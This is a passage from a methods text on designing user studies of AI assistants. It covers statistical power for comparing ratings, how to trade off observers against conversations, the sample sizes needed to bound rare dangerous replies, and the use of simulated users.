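The sum of effects and the invented variances from the section on participants who judge themselves give a rough idea of what 100 conversations per assistant can detect. If each participant uses all four assistants, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 points between two assistants in the participants' ratings. If each assistant has its own 100 participants, the difference must be 0.44 points for the same chance. Comparing every pair of the four assistants takes six tests, and dividing the 5% significance threshold by six to allow for this raises the detectable difference in the first design to 0.35 points.

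More observers make each conversation's score more reliable, but the same hours could go to more conversations. The best balance depends on how long conversing and observing each take. The table gives the working hours per assistant, for participants and observers together, needed to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the observers' ratings. The calculation assumes that a conversation takes 20 minutes, roughly what Dou and colleagues found, and that a different set of observers reads each conversation.

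| Observers per conversation | Conversations needed | Hours, rating the whole | Hours, rating each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 95 | 167 |
| 2 | 157 | 67 | 156 |
| 3 | 125 | 59 | 167 |
| 5 | 100 | 57 | 200 |

For quick ratings of whole conversations, using three observers per conversation instead of one saves more than a third of the hours, but going from three to five saves almost nothing. For ratings of every reply, the number of observers hardly matters up to three, so it is enough to use one or two observers and rate more conversations. A second observer is still needed on part of the sample to measure agreement. The table treats both kinds of rating as equally noisy, which puts ratings of every reply at a disadvantage, because an average of fifteen marks is usually steadier than a single mark.

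Checking for rare dangers requires a large sample. If observers find no dangerous reply in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of that size would contain none. To show with the same confidence that an assistant endangers fewer than one user in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 conversations without finding any, which would take 140 hours if one observer spent 2.8 minutes on each.

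Simulated users are most useful at large scale, because they can produce thousands of conversations for a few hundred dollars. Human observers can then check the ones that look dangerous. The number of dangerous conversations found this way won't apply to real users, who push back more and explain less. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the researcher should report that too.
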